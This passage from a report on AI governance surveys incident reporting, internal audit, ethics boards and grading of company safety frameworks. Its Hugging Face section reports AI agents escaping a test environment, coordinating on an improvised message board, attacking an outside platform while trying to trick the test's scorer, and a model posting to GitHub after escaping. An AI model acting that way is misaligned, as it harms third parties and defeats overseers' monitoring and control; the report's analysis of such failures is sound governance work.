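Governments would receive the most information, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would learn about test results, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company built its model. For example, Company A would tell its rivals how criminals had misused Model A, but not what data it had used to train the model. A developer would receive others' reports only if it contributed its own.

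Companies still have reasons not to report. A report can damage a developer's reputation or help someone sue it, and a duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from reports that go to other developers, though there are so few frontier developers that the others could often guess which one a report came from. They also propose legal protection for companies that report, penalties for false reports, and a deposit that each developer gets back gradually if it takes part in good faith.

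The agency receiving the reports needs staff who can understand them and the power to act on them, or the information will be of little use. It also has to keep the reports secure, since a collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would be valuable to an attacker. Kolt and colleagues left open how soon a developer should report. Timing matters a great deal when an incident is still in progress, because a report that arrives a month later is too late to stop the current attack, even if it helps prevent another.

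### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver was a research model OpenAI had kept for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The models were running without the safeguards OpenAI usually applies to its public products.

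About 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The outside investigators found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

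A plan built around deployment would have helped little here. ChatGPT's users had complained about GPT-4o, and in the invented case customers noticed that Model D was failing. The research model had no customers, so OpenAI depended on its own monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company later accepted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Blocking accounts or limiting customers' prompts would have had no effect, because the agents were working for OpenAI.

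O'Brien and colleagues wrote only about models in use by customers, so internal use was outside their paper's scope. Their four stages could cover it too if a developer changed what goes into them. The developer would need limits on how many agents can run, for how long and with what internet access, and a person on duty with the authority to stop a test. Its list of people to warn would have to include outsiders whom an escaped model might attack, as well as customers. It would also have to apply the plan as soon as a model can act by itself, which may be during training.

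The incident is also a problem for coordinated pausing, because the scheme relies on tests to reveal danger and here the harm occurred during a test. Alaga and Schuett had foreseen part of this problem when they compared some evaluations to experiments that make a virus more dangerous to study it, and warned that an irresponsible tester could increase the risk.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI linked these measures both to the breach and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity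 threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI paused alone, and its decision did not bind other developers. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test of Astra would have obliged other participants to pause work on similar models.

Responsible reporting fits the incident better, because Kolt and colleagues included unreleased models and near misses. Their proposal would have called for OpenAI to report the breach. It would probably also have covered a separate case, in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes that case, which OpenAI made public the day before it took responsibility for the breach. But a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and for several days Hugging Face knew more about the breach than OpenAI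 did.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two people from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined events up to 13 July, so they did not cover OpenAI's response in the following week. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for much more in such cases, including the ability to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A developer could agree to such terms in its response plan, before an incident gives it a reason to limit what investigators see.

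## Dividing responsibility inside the company

Before a developer can stop a test or withdraw a model, someone inside the company has to notice the danger and have the authority to act. Someone else should check that this arrangement would work in practice. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI companies divide these jobs using a model that most listed companies already follow.

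### The three lines

The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers and lawyers, who help the first line and challenge its judgements. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

At an AI research company, responsibility in the first line would start with the research lead on a project and rise to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives, because each might leave a problem to the other. In the second line, a chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process.

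Technical safety and policy teams could also do second-line work. Schuett thinks companies should probably avoid this, because these teams rarely consider risk management their job. But they may be the only people outside the project who understand the model well enough to challenge the research lead, so a risk officer hired from a bank would need their help.

The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that any big technology company or AI research lab had adopted it, although the technology companies seemed to have internal audit teams.

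### One release decision

Suppose Company A wants to release Model B, which scored just below the company's capability threshold for biology. The decision might pass through the company as follows.

| Who | What they should do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First line: research lead | Run the tests and report what the model can do | The lead wants to meet the launch date and stops testing once the score looks safe |
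| Second line: risk team | Ask how hard the testers tried, and have more tests run if necessary | The team sees only the results that the research lead chose to show it |
| Third line: internal audit | Check whether the testing and the challenge to it deserve trust | The auditors arrive after the release, or soften their report to please the chief executive |
| Board of directors | Weigh the reports and delay the release if necessary | The directors lack the time or the will to overrule the chief executive |

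Three checks look much safer than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each line has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the chances are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time:

0.2³ = 0.008

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the first line's test results are misleading in a way that nobody working from them could detect. If the other two lines rely on those results, the chance that everyone misses the flaw is about 11%:

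0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

It would be better to let the risk team or the auditors order their own tests than to add a fourth reader of the same results, which would hardly help.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these companies lacked the third line. An internal audit function is a permanent team assigned to judge whether the company's risk management works, so occasional checks by employees do not count.

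The auditors would look at how the company decides which dangers to test for. They would sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who build a model often test it too and may play down a worrying score. They could check security by hiring outsiders to attack the company's systems. They would also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework. Employees have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because pausing as promised would be very expensive.

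Internal audit reports to the board because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief risk officer gives directors an estimate of the risk, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust it. An auditor who answered to the chief executive would find it hard to report that a project the chief executive favoured had skipped its tests.

Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. Directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that an internal audit team would have changed the outcome, since many details of the dispute were not public.

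Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager threatened to fire them for raising a safety concern could take the concern to the auditors, who would inform the board. Sensitive details would stay inside the company. Outside auditors are a useful complement, but they may lack context and usually review the company only periodically.

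Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. First, it slows work down, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Second, senior managers can find informal ways to influence the auditors. Third, the quality of the team's work depends on its members' skills, and few people know both auditing and AI. A company could train auditors in AI or AI governance experts in auditing, and Schuett recommends a mixture of the two.

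The paper left open how to set up such a team. At Arcadia Impact, a separate organisation, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They favour employing a head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, so that the company can keep its most sensitive material in-house.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer, but they can miss technical failures when a company's paperwork is good. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but had not fixed known flaws in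 its software.

High-risk areas in most industries are audited once a year. That might be often enough for the board's procedures but not for the tests of a particular model, since major AI models appear about every 110 days, according to an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. For sudden problems, Gomez and colleagues suggest quick reviews that take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Even a quick review would be too slow for a release planned for next month, unless the board was willing to wait.

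### Designing an ethics board

Some companies have added an ethics board, which is separate from the board of directors and is meant to promote ethical conduct. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices involved. Schuett and Carlier were at GovAI, and Reuel was at Stanford.

The ethics board could advise the directors, review releases and research publications, help with risk assessments, or check risk management in general. It could also interpret the company's ethical principles and hear from whistleblowers. Most of these duties overlap with other people's work. Schuett and colleagues consider the overlap worthwhile when the stakes are high, but warn that other teams may become less careful if they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes.

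An internal ethics board consists of employees, who know the company and can get information easily, but management can disband it. An external board is a separate legal body under contract with the company, so the company can agree to be bound by its decisions. Even then, the board can't physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues knew of.

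**Membership.** In 2019, Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting a board choose its later members and forbidding the company to remove anyone over the substance of a decision, to protect the board's independence. Members also need enough time. The ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, had only two official meetings a year.

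**Decision rules.** A board of ten needs six votes if decisions require a majority of all members, but only four if they require a majority of those present and seven attend. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority could prevent a board from acting. A rule requiring two-thirds of members to agree favours the company if the vote is to block a release, and favours caution if the vote is to approve one. A board that can meet only at the company's request may also be unable to respond to an emergency.

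A company that pays its ethics board directly can threaten to cut off the funding. Meta instead funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The Oversight Board's annual budget was $20 million. An ethics board also needs information from several sources, since managers may leave out bad news.

In 2022, nine of the 11 members of Axon's advisory board resigned after the company announced plans for drones with Tasers for use in schools without consulting the board first. Public resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the advisers most likely to object next time.

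### When all three lines fail

Banks have used the three lines for years and still had scandals. At Wells Fargo, where employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, all three lines failed together over several years, according to *Operational Risk* (2026), a vendor's guide to the model.

Critics of the model in finance, whose arguments Schuett reviewed in 2022, say that the first line earns more by taking risks, and that the second may be too close to the first or know too little to challenge it. They also say that internal audit depends on the skill of a few people, and that having several lines can create a false sense of security because each team assumes another is dealing with the problem.

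The second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line shows it. In 2020, members of a banking trade group reported a sharp fall in incidents that caused non-financial risk losses. In *Three Lines of Defense*, Hoefer, Cooke and Curry (2020) doubted that banks had suddenly become more careful, and thought that business might have slowed or, more worryingly, that reporting systems were failing to cope. A safety team that stops hearing about problems should consider the same possibilities.

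Reputability (2013) studied more than 40 corporate crises, inside and outside finance, and traced nearly all of them to ordinary human behaviour and the way companies organise and lead people. If that is right, changing formal roles and reporting lines won't help much when the chief executive punishes people for reporting bad news.

Defenders reply that the model should be improved rather than replaced. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), published by FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, lists isolated knowledge, disputed accountability and duplicated work among the model's problems, but still uses it to examine how firms manage risk. *The three lines of defence* reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander have revised their versions. Some banks placed risk controllers inside the first line, which brought them closer to the business but proved expensive.

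Schuett likewise argues that the results depend on how a company applies the model. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines reduce risk, and treated both the model's popularity and the scandals as weak evidence.

The research on internal audit alone is somewhat better. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But perceived risk may differ from actual risk, and these companies are a poor guide to a company training frontier models. The case for internal audit at AI developers rests mainly on the argument that someone should check the work of the people who oversee risk management.

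### What developers have in 2026

In the 2024 version of the internal audit paper, Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding about big technology companies, because Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has one. Schuett most likely meant that none had a team covering the dangers of frontier AI, which corporate auditors often neglected. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' governance as a whole.

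OpenAI has a board-level Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The committee has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, according to a report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). This is more power than most ethics boards have. OpenAI released Astra, but the release alone doesn't reveal whether the committee demanded changes first. OpenAI's pauses in training that summer show that the company can change its plans, but not whether the committee was responsible.

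Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

The teams below the committee have been less settled. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A committee of part-time directors depends heavily on such staff, so its formal power may matter less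 if those staff leave.

Google DeepMind has had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett described in 2024 as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier write that an earlier internal committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. This is evidence that the committee was involved, but they don't report what would have happened without it.

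Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes in detail who decides what. Anthropic's experts draft a report on the risks and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They normally make these decisions before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. But both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

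Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and oversees how the company carries it out. The three lines model would give these jobs to different people. Anthropic compensates in part by letting staff report suspected breaches to someone other than the officer, and a report about the officer must go to at least one board member. It also promises regular internal reviews, but the policy doesn't assign them to an audit team that reports to the board. A yearly outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

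The trust could be a stronger check. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, gives the trust the general power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. These powers also don't show that the trust has ever changed a decision about a model.

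Anthropic has published clearer evidence of what an internal review can do. In 2024 it reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its testing, but it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

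## Writing a safety framework and judging it

Anthropic could relax the deadline it had missed because the deadline came from its own safety framework. A company decides how strict its framework is and can usually rewrite it. Outsiders therefore have to judge how much the framework requires as well as whether the company follows it.

### The parts of a framework

METR, which introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, compared the 12 that companies had published by the end of 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and counts how many of the policies contain each one.

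| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will protect the model weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop people misusing a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
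| Full elicitation | How testers will draw out all that a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that it keeps its promises | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, had all nine elements. The gaps matter because the elements depend on one another. A threshold is of little use if testers fail to draw out what the model can do. A promise to halt is hard to enforce if the company hasn't said which abilities would trigger it. The Korean company Naver, for example, gave conditions for holding back a model but no capability thresholds.

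METR checked whether each element was present, which reveals little about its quality. The count is also out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's blog.

### One rule and its loopholes

At the centre of most frameworks are if-then rules, which tie a test result to an action. The following rule for Company A is a simplified version of one in OpenAI's framework:

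> If Model B can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, Company A will not release it until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

The rule names an ability, a group of people, a harm and a consequence. It still leaves Company A several ways out.

| Wording | How Company A could escape | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "can give" | The tests are inconclusive, so it treats the model as safe | The rule applies unless tests rule the ability out |
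| "meaningful help" | Novices do better with the model, but it calls the gain modest | A rise of ten percentage points in the share who complete a set list of laboratory tasks |
| "release" | It calls a launch to selected customers a preview | No access for anyone outside the testing team |
| "sufficiently minimise" | The managers who want the launch decide what is sufficient | Independent testers spend four weeks trying to get round the safeguards and fail |

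OpenAI's original also measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the comparison doesn't become easier to pass as other models improve.

Company A could also rewrite the rule the week before a launch. With a notice period and a named decision-maker, the complete rule might read:

> Nobody outside the testing team gets access to Model B until either a trial has ruled out that it raises the share of science graduates who complete the listed laboratory tasks by ten percentage points or more, or independent testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to get round the safeguards. The head of safety decides whether either condition is met. Changes to this rule take effect after 60 days.

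An outsider with the records could check each part of this version. Ten points may still be far too lax, but critics could argue about the number instead of what "meaningful" means.

Disputes over real rules have already arisen. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and lists the case as an evasion of the rules. The Midas Project campaigns on such breaches, so its reading is not neutral. The dispute would be much easier to settle if the rule named the safeguards and the date they were due.

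OpenAI's next important rating had clearer effects. Its framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for one rated "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs about Astra. Those signs contributed to that summer's training delays, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework by then. Anyone checking whether OpenAI kept its commitments therefore needs the version in force at the time.

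### GovAI's grading rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way for governments, researchers and campaigners to grade these frameworks. All three authors were at GovAI. They thought public grades might push companies to compete on safety, and that regulators would need practice in judging frameworks before the law required it. The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators.

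| Criterion | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does it allow for mistakes and surprises? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
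| Compliance | Are staff likely to follow it? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have the means and independence? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the promises and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? | Expert review, implementation audits |

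Graders give the framework one of six grades, from A to F, on each criterion. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework meets the core of the criterion but has notable gaps, and an F means almost every part needs work.

A company can earn a high grade for feasibility by promising very little. Partly for this reason, an average of the seven grades would mislead, and Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They do suggest, in a footnote, that anyone who wants one could multiply weighted scores for effectiveness (the first two criteria), adherence (the next three) and assurance (the last two). Multiplying penalises a serious weakness. Suppose one framework scores 1 for effectiveness and 4 for each of the others, while a second scores 3 for all three. Both average 3, but their products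 differ:

1 × 4 × 4 = 16

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

However, the weights in the suggested formula don't affect the comparison. Doubling the weight on effectiveness turns 16 into 32 and 27 into 54, so the ratio between the two frameworks' scores stays the same. To make effectiveness count for more, the grader would have to raise its score to a power. Squaring it leaves the first framework at 16 and raises the second to 81.

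Alaga and colleagues describe three ways to use the rubric, including surveys and Delphi studies. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade the framework and explain their grades. This method requires the fewest resources, but the experts usually see only public documents. In a Delphi study, they also read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and may then change their grades. The discussion can correct mistakes, but it takes time, and people may defer to the most prominent expert.

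In an audit, the graders get confidential information. If the company cooperates, they can interview staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests. An audit is by far the best method for grading feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Graders in a survey would largely have to guess at those criteria, because a published policy seldom shows whether the safety team has enough people or whether managers overrule it.

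### Grading a passage

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first system for blocking requests for such help. It also lists access controls, red-teaming, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security measures. Anthropic says the specifics may change, but that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" and publish updates in its risk reports.

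A C for transparency seems fair. Anthropic names the safeguards and gives a fixed point of comparison, which many promises lack. But it doesn't explain in the passage how to measure robustness. A new filter might stop more attacks than the old one but fail completely against a few. Anthropic could also drop one safeguard, strengthen another and call the combination equally robust, and readers could not check that claim from the policy alone.

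The passage does better on robustness, as the rubric defines it, and might get a B. The safeguards work in different ways, so an attacker who gets past a filter may still face another control. Anthropic keeps testing them and expects to change them. The passage's main weakness is that it doesn't state a safety margin, such as a promise to apply the protections before a model reaches the threshold.

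Another grader could reasonably disagree with both grades. They might raise transparency to a B because a full description of the filters would help attackers, and lower robustness to a D because the red-teaming in this passage tests only the safeguards. Alaga and colleagues want companies to stress test the framework itself, including its assumptions about who would attack and how. The words "Specifics may change" count in Anthropic's favour on revisions and against it on clarity. A workshop would bring out these differences but might not resolve them.

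Later assessments have used other criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, which makes disagreements easier to locate, but the choice of weights is still a matter of judgment.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index used a panel of seven experts, including Robert Trager, who also holds a post at GovAI. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− even though neither had published a framework, because the panel gave them some credit for Chinese regulation.

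### When a competitor is less careful

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, found explicit or implicit references to this idea in at least six of 13 frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

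The clauses rely on marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the risk that exists without it. Comparing a model with what people could do before is often sensible, but comparing it with a competitor's model can cause problems. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for instance, a model reached the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could help someone build the same weapon, neither model would meet that test.

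OpenAI's clause is the most careful of those quoted in the brief. To relax its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim.

Even these conditions can fail if companies misjudge each other. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 people a year seeking dangerous help from their model. Each company's safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten people succeed with each model. Both companies have adopted OpenAI's clause, and each sets its safeguards to stop half a percentage point more than it believes the other's do. But neither can see everything the other does, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by one point.

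| Step | What the company believes | What it does | Total successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Both stop 99% | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 1 | A thinks B stops 98% | A drops to 98.5% | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| 2 | B thinks A stops 97.5% | B drops to 98% | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| 3 | A thinks B stops 97% | A drops to 97.5% | 25 + 20 = 45 |
| 4 | B thinks A stops 96.5% | B drops to 97% | 25 + 30 = 55 |

The total nearly triples, even though no step lets through more than ten extra people out of 2,000 and each company always believes its own model is safer. If both companies had published accurate figures at the start, neither could have used the clause. OpenAI's clause commits OpenAI to share information, but it can't make a competitor do so.

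Mistakes of this kind are likely. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure their own models' abilities and safeguards, let alone a competitor's, and that the frameworks do not explain how they would do it. Competitive pressure also gives companies a reason to think poorly of a rival's precautions.

Accurate information would not remove the problem entirely. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If two companies' chatbots give dangerous medical advice, more people will receive it than if only one does. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

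Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation instead has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

The case for these clauses is most convincing when the competitor's model is just as capable and anyone can download it. Company A's strict filters would then stop few criminals while still obstructing biologists and security staff. If those customers moved to a careless competitor, more people would use the less safe model. A clause that requires a public announcement is also better than a quiet breach, because governments at least learn that the company is lowering its safeguards and why.

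Anthropic also argues more broadly for tying its promises to what other developers do. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree the problem is real, but they think a company that believes this should push harder for regulation.

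These arguments justify a narrow clause that would cover only misuse, apply only when outsiders had confirmed that an equally capable model was available for download, and lapse if circumstances changed. They don't justify relaxing protections against loss of control. Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and they cost about the same.

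### Criticism of frameworks as a type

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks too vague and not cautious enough. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model "substantially" increased a risk, and neither company had stated how much risk it would accept. Some dangers may also come from many companies' products together, as the effects of climate change do, and no single company's policy can limit those dangers. The federation warned that frameworks might make legislation seem less urgent. It still thought the frameworks were better than nothing and that companies should keep writing them.

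Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered a harsher critique in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which examines five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their institute expects superhuman AI to end in disaster unless the field changes course. They object that companies list and guard against the dangers they can foresee, when they should estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of. They compare the companies' approach to crossing a minefield with a plan for only the mines one can detect.

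They also add words that they think the companies left out. Google DeepMind, for example, describes safeguards for models that reach a critical level, but it can apply them only to models it has *assessed* as reaching that level, so a dangerous model that its tests miss gets no extra protection. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not understand the subject well enough.

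Collman and colleagues are right about confidence, because a poor test score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Their remedy, putting a probability on every source of risk, is harder to defend as a basis for decisions. Righetti's estimate for one narrow danger was already very uncertain, and estimates for unknown dangers would rest on even less evidence. But a company could publish a rough estimate with its uncertainty, giving critics something definite to dispute, without letting that estimate determine whether it releases a model.

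They complained that Anthropic had standards for security and deployment but none for training itself. Another developer, OpenAI, has now partly addressed this gap. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. So far OpenAI has offered only initial guidelines, and it says it is working on a framework to codify them.

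### What a written promise allows outsiders to check

The main defence of frameworks is that outsiders can hold a company to them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of evading its own rules only because OpenAI had published them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current policy, argues in *responsible scaling policy v3* that people should treat frameworks as works in progress, "rather than sacred cows".

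One goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap is specific enough to check, because it requires a report that an outsider could ask for. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and a written report would compare the two. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and it describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

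A company that makes precise promises can also be tempted to avoid triggering them. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. They concluded that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They also worried that others would use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

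By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. It described the industry's frameworks as having "weak teeth". It found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so even a visible breach might not affect whether a model is released.

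On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier in research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation. Dated records could show whether Anthropic waited 14 days, but someone must still decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts. The six-week delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a company can do more than its framework promises as well as less.

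## From research to the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Most of the companies that have published safety frameworks did so after promising governments that they would. Developers made two sets of voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that no law requires. They made the first to the White House in July 2023 and the second to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Between the two, the British government published a long list of safety practices for developers to consider. All three texts contain practices that GovAI's researchers had recommended. The research may have shaped the texts, or the same recommendations may have been common across the field.

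### What would show influence

Four kinds of evidence could connect a government text to GovAI. They are listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. **A citation or acknowledgement.** The drafters know where their ideas came from, so their word counts for most, especially if they cite a paper as the source of a particular practice.
2. **A role in drafting.** If a GovAI researcher helped to write the text, GovAI's ideas had a way in, though this doesn't show which ones were used.
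3. **Distinctive wording.** An unusual phrase or detail from a GovAI paper is unlikely to turn up in a government text by chance.
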